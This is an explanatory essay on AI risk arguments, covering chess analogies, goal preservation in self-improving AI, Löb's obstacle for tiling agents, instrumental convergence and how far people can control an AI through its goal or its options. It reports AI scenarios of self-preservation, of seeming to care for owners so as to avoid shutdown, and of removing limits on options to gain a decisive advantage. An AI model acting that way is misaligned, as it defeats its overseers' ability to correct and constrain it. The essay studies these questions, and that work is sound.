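Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think chess is a misleading guide to what AI will be able to do. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they argue that human limitations matter less in most real-world tasks than they do in chess. In many tasks, they think, trained people already perform close to the best possible level, and most of the remaining error comes from chance. They also distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to change one's surroundings. Modern people have much the same brains as their ancient ancestors but far more power, because they have better knowledge and tools, and those tools now include AI.

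The best argument against generalizing from chess is that a chess player's success depends almost entirely on choosing moves, while success elsewhere often depends on things that good choices can't quickly provide. A drug company has to wait for patients to respond to a treatment, however clever its chemists are. The developers of the chess engine Leela could improve it through huge numbers of quick practice games, but nobody can repeat a clinical trial that quickly or that often.

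This position can be tested. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that AI won't do much better than trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. It would count against them if AI clearly and repeatedly did much better at either, or if it went well past people in areas where they had seemed to be near the limit. This has happened on a small scale in odds chess, where players had assumed that an engine couldn't beat a master who started with an extra rook.

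Yudkowsky and Soares, in their answer about Stockfish on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, draw the opposite lesson from chess. Their best argument is that the real world is richer than chess and people understand its rules less well, so a more capable agent has more ways to win that its opponents haven't thought of. Chess players know all the rules of their game, so no opponent can surprise them with a new one, as unfamiliar physics would have surprised the eleventh-century householder.

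In Yudkowsky's story "The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect" (2025), a chess player called Mr. Humman objects to the idea of a single scale of skill because he thinks reality is too complicated for one side simply to be better. Another character, Tessa, replies that a clever person can always think of complications, but still has to work out whether they change the result. She is right that a complication doesn't automatically help the weaker side. A response by apriiori accepts that large rating gaps reflect real differences in skill, but points out that a good move against one opponent may be a bad one against another. That dependence on the opponent helped the weaker player against KataGo and the stronger player in odds chess.

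Yudkowsky and Soares's view would be less plausible if agents with ample resources kept getting more capable but stopped getting better results in rich domains. It would also be less plausible if people kept finding easy ways to defeat the most capable agents after each repair, as they did with KataGo. An AI that failed because it had almost no resources would be weaker evidence against the view, because their view doesn't require intelligence to succeed with no resources at all.

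Leela can lose to a weak player when it starts with too few pieces. One reader of the LessWrong post, who had played only about 15 ordinary games of chess, played Leela without its bishops and knights and won after about nine attempts. The reader exchanged pieces until Leela had so few possible moves that the reader could check each one for danger. People might similarly handicap a superhuman AI by denying it money, network access and anyone willing to act on its advice. But Leela can regain a lost piece only by getting a pawn to the far end of the board, while an AI in the real world might find many ways to acquire what it lacked.

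## Can a designer trust a successor whose actions it cannot foresee?

An AI that can acquire money and computers can use them to build a better AI. People who forecast the distant future from an AI's goal often imagine a *seed AI*, an initial system that can improve itself and whose design shapes everything that follows. They can use its goal to predict that future only if each version passes the goal on to the next.

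Small risks add up over many versions. Suppose each version has a 99% chance of handing on its goal intact. After 100 handovers, the chance that the original goal survives is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If the last version then faces the ten options, and doesn't care about A if it has lost the goal, the chance of A is about 68%. This is true even though the last version can tell which options lead to A. For a goal to have a 99% chance of surviving a million changes, the risk at each change would have to be about one in 100 million.

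### Judging a new goal by the old one

These risks need not stay constant, because a capable agent would have a reason to reduce them. Suppose the agent that wants A can rewrite its goal before it chooses. Keeping its present goal is best by the standard of that goal, since an agent that stopped caring about A would reach A only half the time. The rewritten agent might be satisfied with its results, but the current agent gives that satisfaction no weight.

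Bostrom points out that this argument applies only to final goals. An agent should change its subgoals whenever it learns something useful, just as a driver picks another route when he hears that the bridge is closed. Bostrom also thinks that, for software, keeping a goal can matter more than surviving. If a program has a thousand copies, deleting one loses little as long as the others still have the same goal.

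Besides promises and storage space, Bostrom lists pressure from others as a reason for an agent to change its goal. If an AI's owners can inspect its goal and will switch it off unless it cares about their welfare, the AI may best serve its present goal by starting to care. An agent may also have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate.

People often seem happy to let their values drift, and Bostrom suggests that this may be because they don't know exactly what those values are. For example, someone who doesn't like children may decide to have one, expecting to love it for its own sake. An agent can deliberately protect only the values it can identify, and a trained AI may be no better than its developers at identifying the values it has learned.

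A goal can also lose its clear meaning when the agent's picture of the world changes. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, describe an AI whose goal is to make as much diamond as possible, with diamond defined as a certain arrangement of atoms. If the AI comes to model the world in terms of quantum physics, it has to decide what in the new model counts as an atom. The argument for goal stability can't settle this, because the AI can't use its present goal to judge between two translations unless it already knows what that goal means in the new terms. The translation is probably manageable for diamond, since a better physics must still explain why there seemed to be atoms, but it may be much harder for "flourishing humans".

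### Approving moves that nobody has seen

A parent AI may want to preserve its goal but be unable to. When it builds a more capable successor, it has to know that the successor will serve the goal, and by Vinge's Principle it can't learn this by predicting each of the successor's actions. Soares and Fallenstein compare checking that a military drone obeys its rules of engagement, which present methods could do, with checking an artificial general that has to run a whole war.

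Reasoning about a smarter agent without predicting its actions is called *Vingean reflection*. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* gives the informal example of Deep Blue's programmers, who trusted it to try to win. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian AI safety organisation, summarises a technical report by Fallenstein and Soares. According to the summary, the ordinary theory of rational choice doesn't capture such reasoning. An agent that maximises expected utility in the textbook way scores the option "build the successor" by working out its consequences, including everything the successor would do.

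The formal alternative is to prove something about all of the successor's actions at once. Arbital's rule is that, in such a proof, what the successor senses, thinks and does may appear only inside *quantifiers*, phrases such as "for all".

Suppose a program controls the gates of a dam, and its goal is that the town below never floods. It takes an action only if it can prove from its axioms, which cover arithmetic, the river and the dam, that the action is safe. It is considering handing the gates to a successor with the same axioms and the same rule, which searches for proofs a thousand times faster. The parent would like to reason as follows:

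1. For every action, if the successor takes it, the successor has proved it safe.
2. For every action, if the successor has proved it safe, it is safe.
3. So for every action, if the successor takes it, it is safe.

The parent can establish line 1 by reading the successor's code. Line 3 is enough to approve the handover, and the argument never refers to a particular gate. But the parent can't prove line 2, even though the successor uses the parent's own axioms and the parent relies on those axioms every time it opens a gate.

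Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) named this difficulty the *Löbian obstacle* in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. Tiling agents approve successors that are very similar to themselves, including in their goals, so the design repeats like tiles across a floor.

### Löb's theorem

In logic, a *theory* is a set of axioms together with everything that follows from them. It is consistent if it never proves both a claim and its negation. The logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 that if a theory containing basic arithmetic proves "if P is provable in this theory, then P", it also proves P.

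To see why, let P be any claim at all, such as "opening every gate in a storm is safe". The theory can carry out each of these steps itself:

1. Suppose the theory proves "if P is provable, then P".
2. Arithmetic allows us to construct a sentence L that amounts to "if L is provable, then P".
3. If L is provable, then the theory can also prove *that* L is provable, because checking a proof is routine calculation.
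4. From L and "L is provable", the theory can derive P. So if L is provable, P is provable.
5. By line 1, if P is provable, then P. So if L is provable, then P.
6. Line 5 is exactly what L says, and the theory has just proved it. So L is provable.
7. By line 5 again, P.

If the parent could prove, for every action, that the action is safe if the successor has proved it safe, then the parent's theory would prove that every action is safe, including opening every gate in a storm. With sound axioms, the parent can prove this conditional only for actions it can already prove safe, and it doesn't need to trust the successor about those.

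Soares and Fallenstein start from a better-known special case of Löb's theorem, Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. If P is the claim that 0 = 1, Löb's theorem implies that a consistent theory can't prove its own consistency.

The parent couldn't approve even an exact copy of itself by this reasoning, so the obstacle doesn't depend on the successor being cleverer. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) observes that an agent thinking of rewriting its code can't even affirm that the reasoning it used beforehand is sound.

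The same problem affects many standard models of knowledge. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several logics widely used in philosophy, computer science and game theory become inconsistent once they allow sentences that refer to themselves. Logics of knowledge usually assume that whatever an agent knows is true. This assumption is line 1 of the derivation, for every P, with "known" in place of "provable". The paper offers two replacement logics that avoid the problem.

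### Trust that runs down

The parent *can* prove line 2 for a successor with a weaker theory. Call the theory with only the original axioms T0. Let T1 be T0 plus the axiom that everything T0 proves is true, let T2 add the same axiom about T1, and so on. An agent that uses T1 can fully trust a successor that uses T0. An agent that uses T100 can build one that uses T99, which can build one that uses T98. After 100 generations the latest agent uses T0, and it can't approve a successor this way.

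An agent can reason in a weaker theory than its parent and still be more capable. The axioms that separate T100 from T0 are about what other theories can prove, and they would hardly ever matter for running a dam. A successor that uses T99 but finds proofs a thousand times faster would control floods much better than its parent, though it would be permitted one fewer generation of successors.

A seed AI could start a trillion levels up and would probably never run out of levels. This might be good enough in practice, but it is a strange way to reason. Each agent relies completely on its own theory but can't fully trust a successor that uses the same theory, even though nothing has made the theory less reliable.

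Benja Fallenstein proposed a remedy called *parametric polymorphism*. Roughly, it replaces the level's number with a letter, κ, which stands for an unspecified whole number. The parent uses a theory of level κ and trusts theories of level κ − 1. Since no agent in the series learns what κ is, they can all use the same axioms and the same rule. The guarantee is weaker, because the parent can prove only that the town will stay dry for κ more generations, not forever. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff accept that technical methods like this get around the obstacle without fully solving the puzzle behind it.

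The parent could also stop at line 1. A post in the feed *LessWrong (30+ Karma)* suggests proving that there will be safety proofs in the future, instead of proving safety directly. The dam's parent would approve a successor because each of the successor's actions would come with a proof. People who trusted the axioms could then conclude that the town was safe, but the parent never could. The idea also needs an adjustment before an agent can trust itself in this way.

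*Paradoxes of rational agency* considers letting the successor think but not act. The successor might find a clever gate setting and submit it to the parent. The parent would have to accept one judgement at a time instead of vouching for all of them in advance. For a machine that rewrites its own code, this could mean limiting which parts it may rewrite. But the parent would have to stay in charge, and a successor that waits for permission loses some of the advantage of being faster.

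### Probabilities instead of proofs

A parent may not need proof to trust its successor. Suppose it has to decide, before anyone can see which of the ten options lead to A, whether to force its successor to pick the fourth or leave the choice open. Forcing the fourth gives A a 50% chance. If the parent is only 70% sure that the successor wants A, and expects it to try to avoid A otherwise, leaving the choice open still gives almost 70%. The parent does better by trusting a successor it seriously doubts, but if each of 100 generations carried the same 30% risk, the original goal would almost certainly be lost.

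Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the result on inferring goals, pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. But self-reference can still cause trouble, as in the sentence "I give this sentence a probability below 50%". An agent that knows it gives the sentence 80% can see that the sentence is false, and one that knows it gives 20% can see that it is true. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* introduces an approach by Paul Christiano that avoids the contradiction by making the agent's knowledge of its own probabilities very slightly inexact. The agent gives the sentence 50% and can't tell whether the true figure is slightly above or below that. Soares and Fallenstein warned that many of the logical obstacles had carried over into early probabilistic systems.

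Christiano, Fallenstein and Jessica Taylor also developed *reflective oracles*, which let an agent that reasons with probabilities form beliefs about itself and others like it. But Demski explains in *Seeking Collaborators* (2024) that this works by assuming a kind of prophecy, in which a program can look ahead to the output of any program, including itself. Trusting someone is easy if you can foresee everything they will do, so the assumption removes the ignorance that makes the problem hard.

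*Logical induction*, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, addresses that ignorance. The usual argument for obeying the rules of probability is that a bookmaker can exploit anyone who doesn't. If you give rain a 60% chance and no rain a 60% chance, he can sell you a $1 ticket on each for 60 cents, so you pay $1.20 and are certain to get back only $1. You don't know every consequence of your beliefs, and someone who did could exploit you in a similar way. Logical induction therefore requires only that an agent's beliefs not be easy to exploit, where "easy" depends on how long the betting strategy takes to describe and to compute. An agent can then have sensible probabilities for claims it hasn't had time to prove.

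Demski reports Sam Eisenstat's limited tiling result for agents of this kind. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes the gaps that remain. The agent's early beliefs can be almost anything because it hasn't had time to think, so it would be unwise to bind itself to plans based on them. To plan for its own possible states of belief, the agent would also have to assign them probabilities. It can't, because at any time it has probabilities for only a limited list of sentences, and a sentence describing all of those probabilities would be much too long to be on the list.

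### An agent with no reason to rewrite itself

An agent can have a reason to rewrite how it makes decisions even if its goal never changes. Demski and colleagues use a puzzle in which a being that can predict you perfectly tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks you for $10. On tails, it gives you $100, but only if you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a willingness to pay is worth $45 on average. Once the coin lands heads, paying only loses you $10, and an agent that followed either of the two most popular decision theories would refuse. Such an agent would therefore want to rewrite itself before the toss so that it would pay.

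*Updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, tells an agent to do whatever it would have wanted to commit to in advance. Such an agent already pays, so it has no reason to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues prove this for a version that chooses its whole plan at once, assuming that the world is fair, meaning that results depend on what an agent does and not on how it thinks. A plan that includes self-modification is then no better than one that produces the same behaviour without it. They find the result unsatisfying because an agent that settles every choice in advance never has to trust a later self.

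Their more interesting theorem concerns a version of the agent that makes one choice at a time. It knows that its decision rule will select its later action, but not what that action will be. The proof relies on the idea that forcing a later choice can't do better than leaving it to a later self that will pick the best option, as when the parent left the ten options open. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself, though it may be indifferent.

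The theorem needs several strong assumptions. Each modification may change only one later response, so the theorem doesn't cover a rewrite of the whole program. It also assumes that the agent's separate choices don't need to be coordinated. In one of the paper's examples, an agent must press a green or red button twice, with its memory erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red the other time, it will press red this time too and miss the $10.

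The most troubling assumption is that the agent can estimate the value of its later choice as well as if it already knew the choice, or else overestimate it. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and admit that it is "almost a violation" of the principle they are trying to respect. The assumption is harmless in the ten-option example, because the parent knows the odds and can calculate 99.9% without knowing which option the successor will pick. In chess, people estimate how good a player's moves will be from the player's record, but a new successor doesn't have one.

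### Would it apply to a neural network?

Demski considers tiling perhaps the best-motivated approach to the theory of AI safety. In late 2024, he knew of no one else who had worked on it in the past and was still doing so, and he thought the results were still far from offering useful advice that wasn't already obvious. In a reply under his post, a commenter who appears to be Demski writes that he has "lost interest in the Löbian approach" because probabilistic results can be strong enough and rest on less suspicious solutions.

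Critics of the earlier work objected that people make plans for their future selves without proving anything, and that engineers routinely prove facts about particular programs even though no method works for all programs. Both points are true, but the best answer is that people rarely modify their own minds deeply, and never a million times in a row. Everyday confidence isn't nearly enough when the acceptable risk is one in 100 million per change.

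Formal proof may not provide that confidence either. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that an agent's proofs about its surroundings depend on assumed probabilities, including the probability that its memory is reliable, so they are no more trustworthy than statistical calculations. This seems right for proofs about the river and the dam. A proof about the successor's code depends on fewer assumptions, but the parent needs both kinds of proof.

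Löb's theorem blocks line 2 of the parent's argument, but for a trained neural network, nobody can establish even line 1, because no one can tell from its billions of parameters that it acts only when a certain condition holds. There is also no exact statement of its goal to use in a proof.

MIRI's researchers didn't expect practical AIs to act entirely on proofs. One reviewer, in comments published by Open Philanthropy, thought MIRI believed that whatever obstructs proofs would also obstruct reliable reasoning in practice, and the response was that this "doesn't quite capture" the view. Soares and Fallenstein make the more modest case that logic is a good place to start, and they point out that engineers already use formal methods for systems that need very high reliability, such as autopilots.

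They also compare tiling theorems to early work on computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the last and a chess move doesn't. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described how an ideal program could search the tree of possible moves. Nobody could build that program, since the full tree is far too big, but his description showed what practical programs had to approximate. Tiling theorems might do the same for self-improving AI. Engineers could simplify Shannon's ideal into a workable program, but nobody has yet shown how to adapt a tiling theorem to a neural network.

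One reader of Demski's post suggested that researchers might avoid the problem by concentrating on systems that never rewrite their training algorithm, since present-day deep learning can make a system very capable while that algorithm stays fixed. The reply was that nobody knows what algorithm a trained network has learned, so nobody can rule out that it contains something like an agent with its own opinions about self-improvement. Studying what the network would eventually settle into doesn't help, because that would take too long for interesting systems.

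The best reason to think the problem applies to neural networks is that a network that writes the code for another AI is helping to choose a successor, even if its own training algorithm never changes. Theorems about much simpler agents may still not help. For now, the evidence about networks comes from experiments such as the simulated investment fund, in which several newer models inherited a weaker model's drift.

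## Does predictability make goals controllable, and the only thing that is?

If every successor does inherit the first machine's goal, an observer who knows that goal can predict something about the distant future. The fourth step of the argument from prediction to control adds that people can control this goal and nothing else. But a person can predict something without controlling it, and can also change something without being able to predict the result.

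On 2 August 2027 the Moon's shadow will cross southern Spain and Egypt. Astronomers can forecast this to within seconds, but nobody can change it. By contrast, stopping a couple in the street to ask for directions may change which child they later conceive, and so everything that child goes on to do. The question may greatly affect the future, but nobody could use it to make the child a violinist. Vinge had the same doubt about the push that starts his avalanche.

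### Measuring control

Call anything a person can set one way or another a *lever*. How much control a lever gives over a result, A, is the difference it makes to the chance of A:

control = chance of A with the lever set one way − chance of A with it set the other way

Both chances are the ones the person would estimate before acting. For the eclipse, both are 100% whatever the person does, so the control is zero. It is also zero for the question in the street, since a violinist is equally unlikely whether or not anyone asks it. The airport passenger has far more control, because asking his friend to drive to the railway station instead lowers the chance that the car will reach the airport from nearly 100% to nearly 0%.

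A stranger who watches the passenger get into the car, but doesn't know where the passenger will ask to go, might give the airport a 50% chance. The stranger can't predict the destination, although the passenger controls it almost completely. Predicting whether the car will go to the airport requires a probability close to 0 or 1. The passenger has control because the car is much more likely to go to the airport if the passenger asks for it than if the passenger asks for somewhere else.

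The passenger does have to foresee where the car would go under each setting, so Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right that nobody can ensure a good outcome without predicting something. But he can't work that out from a confident forecast of where the car *will* go.

### A goal that may not take hold

In the ten-option example, let the lever be the goal that designers try to give the agent. Suppose the agent acquires the intended goal with probability *r*, and otherwise A still has a one-in-two chance. An agent with *n* options still fails to get what it wants with probability m = (1/2)^n.

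- If the designers aim for an agent that wants A, the chance of A is r(1 − m) + (1 − r)/2.
- If they aim for an agent that wants to avoid A, it is rm + (1 − r)/2.
- The difference is r(1 − 2m).

With ten options, 1 − 2m is about 0.998. If *r* is 0.6, the chance of A is 79.9% under the first setting and 20.1% under the second, so the designers' control over A is about 0.6.

| Number of options | Control if r = 1 | Control if r = 0.6 | Control if r = 0.1 |
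|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.075 |
| 10 | 0.998 | 0.599 | 0.0998 |
| 20 | 0.999998 | 0.599999 | 0.1 |

An agent with only one option does the same thing whatever its goal, so choosing the goal gives its designers no control. Each extra option makes the goal matter more, but control never rises above *r*, because making the agent more capable can't make up for designers not knowing how to give it the goal they chose.

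The one-half cancels out of the subtraction, so control doesn't depend on A's chance when the goal fails to take hold, as long as that chance is the same under both settings. But that chance still affects how good the result is likely to be. If it were 10% instead of 50%, the designers would still have control of about 0.6, but their best available chance of A would fall from 80% to 64%.

If failures reversed the goal, perhaps through a misplaced minus sign, control would fall to (2r − 1)(1 − 2m), which is only about 0.2 when *r* is 0.6. If *r* were below one half, trying to give the agent a goal would make it less likely to achieve that goal.

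Researchers disagree about how high *r* would be for a superhuman agent. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't count training on human feedback as progress, because they see no reason to think its lessons will carry over correctly once a system is in use. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, is more hopeful. He discusses an agent that learned to open chests with keys, but collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. He expects such errors to become less likely as systems become more capable and meet a wider range of situations.

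Thorstad also asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused to give everyone tumours to speed up the research, on the grounds that its purpose was to prevent suffering. A formula for curing cancer quickly would not have included that exception, so the refusal is some evidence that instructions in ordinary language can work better than formulas. It is weaker evidence about what an agent would do if it actually controlled laboratories.

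The value of *r* also depends on how exact the goal has to be. Thorstad points out that a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would count as misaligned on common definitions. Designers might have almost no chance of instilling exactly the values they intended, but a good chance of instilling values that rule out a catastrophe.

### Predictable whatever the goal

Suppose the room with the ten options is dark, and the agent must switch on a light to see which ones lead to A. The agent will switch it on whether it wants A or wants to avoid A. An observer can therefore predict with near certainty that the light will go on, but the designers can't change that by choosing between the two goals.

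The same applies to other cases of instrumental convergence. If an agent is at least 95% likely to acquire more computers under every goal being considered, switching between those goals can change that probability by at most five percentage points. The better someone can predict an agent's behaviour without knowing its goal, the less anyone can control that behaviour by choosing the goal, which is the opposite of what step 4 requires.

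The designers could get around this by choosing from a wider range of goals. They might give the agent an aversion to switching on lights, or an aversion to seeking power, which *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) considers. If such aversions are possible, nobody can be certain that an agent will pursue any particular means. But the designers would have to think of the aversion in advance, and the agent would have to acquire it.

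Tarsney treats an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over final outcomes. His theorems imply that an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely than not to prefer a situation that allows everything another does and something more. Survival roughly fits this description, because a surviving agent could usually do nothing and get whatever would have happened after its destruction. So replacing one ordinary goal with another probably won't remove an agent's interest in survival.

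Many choices are between different kinds of power, and in those the agent's goal matters. One of Tarsney's proofs uses a pair of options that can be illustrated with ten possible results. The first option lets the agent rule out one result, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of one result to 25%, which leaves the other nine at about 8.3% each.

An agent that is happy with every result except one should choose the first, which guarantees a result it likes, while the second gives it a 92% chance. An agent that likes only one of the ten should choose the second, which gives it a 25% chance of that result rather than one in nine. An observer who knows nothing about an agent's goal can't say which it will choose, but a designer who can make the agent easy or hard to please can determine its choice. Tarsney uses this example to prove that no ranking of *all*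 situations by power can predict which ones agents with unknown goals will tend to prefer.

Thorstad separates three claims that people often treat as one: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that many agents will pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses control. He says more money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

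He argues that the leading arguments for convergence don't establish the third claim, which fits the light-switch example. The choice of goal may hardly affect whether an agent gathers resources, but it may greatly affect how much the agent is willing to harm others to get them. Choosing the goal well could therefore give people control over the behaviour that worries them most.

### Levers other than the goal

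Someone who can't change the agent's goal can still limit its options. If the agent's goal is A, cutting its options from ten to one lowers the chance of A from 99.9% to 50%. That is control of 0.499, the same as choosing the goal would give if *r* were 0.5. If designers could instil a chosen goal less than half the time, limiting the options of an agent whose goal was A would give more control over A than trying to choose its goal.

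People can also influence the outcome by changing the number of powerful agents or the balance of power between them. Suppose one agent wants A and another wants to avoid it. If giving the first agent more resources raised its chance of being the one that chooses from 30% to 70%, A would become much more likely, though neither agent's goal had changed. Developers could also delay building an agent. If research in the meantime raised *r* from 0.6 to 0.9, the agent would be more likely to want what its designers intended.

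| Lever | Change | Chance of A | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, with r = 0.6 | From avoiding A to wanting A | 20.1% to 79.9% | 0.60 |
| Options of an agent that wants A | From one to ten | 50% to 99.9% | 0.50 |
| Balance between two opposed agents | From 30% to 70% for the one that wants A | 30.04% to 69.96% | 0.40 |
| Timing, with the goal set to A | From r = 0.6 to r = 0.9 | 79.9% to 94.9% | 0.15 |

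Other assumptions would change the order of the rows in the table. But according to step 4, every row except the first should be zero, and there is no reason to expect that.

Limiting an agent's options moves the result back towards chance, which helps if the agent wants something terrible and does harm if it wants something good. For a real AI, this includes limiting its money, computers and network access. A delay helps only if people learn something during it.

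Finally, people can decide whether to build the agent at all. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if nobody can predict whether advanced AI will be safe, safety researchers should try to reduce the chance that anyone creates it. Researchers would have to distinguish dangerous work from harmless work, and governments would have to suppress the dangerous kind. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite limits on the spread of nuclear weapons as evidence that such efforts can work, though imperfectly. They also mention biologists' plans to screen DNA orders for dangerous sequences.

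They find none of the political options appealing. They suggest that by 2035 a personal computer might have the power of a 2023 supercomputer, so enforcing a ban could require surveillance or controls built into hardware. A ban, like an attempt to give an agent a goal, has only some probability of working, and a partial ban might leave development to whoever was most willing to ignore it.

This lever is central to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* says the book's thesis is that life on Earth will end if AI companies succeed in building machines smarter than people at everything. The word "anyone" in the book's title implies that the builders' intentions would make little difference. In the ten-option example, this would mean that *r* is currently close to zero, so choosing a better goal gives almost no control over whether people survive.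 Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas site that discusses the book, mentions delaying superintelligence everywhere until alignment is guaranteed, which would allow time to make the goal lever work.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) argues that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* should be full of evidence, given its title, but isn't. If this is right, the case for refusing to build superhuman agents is much weaker, but refusing would still change the future.

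In a response to the book, quoted by the blogger segyges, Bostrom says one could equally maintain that if nobody builds it, everyone dies, since most people who ever lived are already dead and the rest will follow. He is addressing whether people *should* refrain from building it, and takes for granted that they could and that a great deal would depend on their choice.

### If one agent comes to dominate

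The best argument for concentrating on goals is that other ways of controlling an AI may not last. *Superintelligence 20*, part of a reading guide to Bostrom's 2014 book, summarises his view that limiting an AI's abilities is a short-term measure, and that at some point people will want to select its motives. According to an essay on the website of IEET, an institute that studies the ethics of new technology, Bostrom holds that people must apply either method *before* an AI becomes superintelligent, because afterwards it could have a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overcome all opposition.

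An agent with such an advantage would have a reason to protect its goal through each change to its design, but for almost any goal it would have a reason to remove limits on its options. Yudkowsky doubts that having several superintelligences would save people from this, because the superintelligences could make agreements with each other that humans couldn't take part in.

To see what follows, suppose that each year the limit on the agent's options has a 10% chance of giving way for good, while the agent's goal has only a 1% chance of being lost. After 20 years the limit has a 12% chance of still being in force, and an intact goal has an 82% chance of having survived. The control that people could have had at the start over whether A happens in year 20 is:

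- by limiting the options, 0.499 × 0.12, or about 0.06
- by choosing the goal with *r* at 0.6, 0.599 × 0.82, or about 0.49

At the start, the goal and the limit give nearly equal control, but after 20 years the goal gives about eight times as much. Both give less control over time, but the limit's control declines faster, so this ratio would keep growing. Someone who cares mostly about the distant future could therefore reasonably treat the goal as the main thing to get right.

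This supports the conclusion that a dominant agent's goal would matter more than anything else about it, but the premises also allow other means of control. A reconstruction of Bostrom's 2014 argument, hosted by the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), mainly claims that people need methods for controlling superintelligent systems through their values. Such methods could be necessary without being the only ones that work. A decision not to build the agent, or not to let any single agent get so far ahead, could last as long as a goal does.

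### Many agents under one law

Hanson thinks people worry too much about AIs' values. He asks readers to imagine having to leave their country and choose another. They would look for somewhere they could prosper and where the law would protect them from theft and violence, rather than study what people in each country say about their values in surveys.

Hanson compares the position people will be in, once machines are vastly more capable than they are, to that of pensioners choosing a country to retire in. Pensioners have few skills to sell, so they mainly need their neighbours to respect their property. He thinks that if AIs use the same law to keep the peace among themselves as they use with people, humans could live comfortably on their savings in a world they hardly understand.

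One of his readers replied that engineers who can make a machine value obedience to the law can presumably give it other values as well. The reply shows that Hanson's proposal is ambiguous about why an AI would obey the law. If it obeys because its designers made it want to, they are controlling it through its goals. If it obeys because other agents would punish it for stealing, its goal matters much less, but somebody has to remain strong enough to punish it. Another reader similarly said that the laws would need effective ways to prevent anyone from centralising power.

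The post *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* objects that Hanson settles for too little. It compares the benefits of trading with the world economy to those of having a world economy whose highest goal is to please you. The second would be better, but designers can get it only if they instil the right goal. People can benefit from trade even when nobody shares their values, so Hanson's approach looks better the lower *r* is.

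A more serious difficulty is that AIs may not need the law that protects people. The abstract of the University of Oxford lecture *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024) argues that humans have reason to value law because they forget things, show favouritism and struggle to coordinate in large numbers. Agents without these limitations have less reason to value it. If AIs found a better way to keep the peace among themselves, they could drop the old rules without putting each other at risk, and Hanson's pensioners would lose their protection.

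Hanson also argues that companies and other large organisations are already superintelligent in some ways compared with a single person, yet competition keeps their behaviour tolerable. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* accepts the comparison up to a point, but replies that AIs will be much more intelligent than organisations. That reply isn't enough alone, because competition depends on how capable rivals are relative to each other. A company with a thousand brilliant engineers can still lose customers to another company with just as many. The comparison fails if one AI pulls far ahead of the others, or if the AIs all cooperate against people.

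The disagreement therefore depends heavily on how large a lead one agent or alliance could get, which also affects how predictable power-seeking is. Tarsney thinks it is easiest to predict when nearly absolute power is within reach, though an agent might still not seek power if that required a very large sacrifice or if its prospects were already excellent. In a world with many powerful agents, seeking power is risky and can rule out other things an agent might want, such as a quiet life, so convergence is much less useful for predicting what it will do. Narayanan and Kapoor think human power comes from tools, which now include AI. If they are right, a runaway lead seems less likely, because the leader's opponents would have AI too.

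Control also depends on whether goals or outside constraints last longer. Competition might keep a constraint in force by giving other agents a reason to defend it, while favouring agents whose goals changed to suit the market. If we swap the two rates in the earlier calculation, so that the goal has a 10% chance of being lost each year and the limit has a 1% chance of failing, choosing the goal gives control of about 0.07 after 20 years, and limiting the options gives about 0.41.

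People can also influence which of these worlds they get. Governments and companies decide who can buy advanced chips, how quickly rivals can copy a new system, and whether one developer may keep its best AI to itself. Those decisions affect how many agents there will be and how far ahead the leader gets, whatever goals people give the agents.
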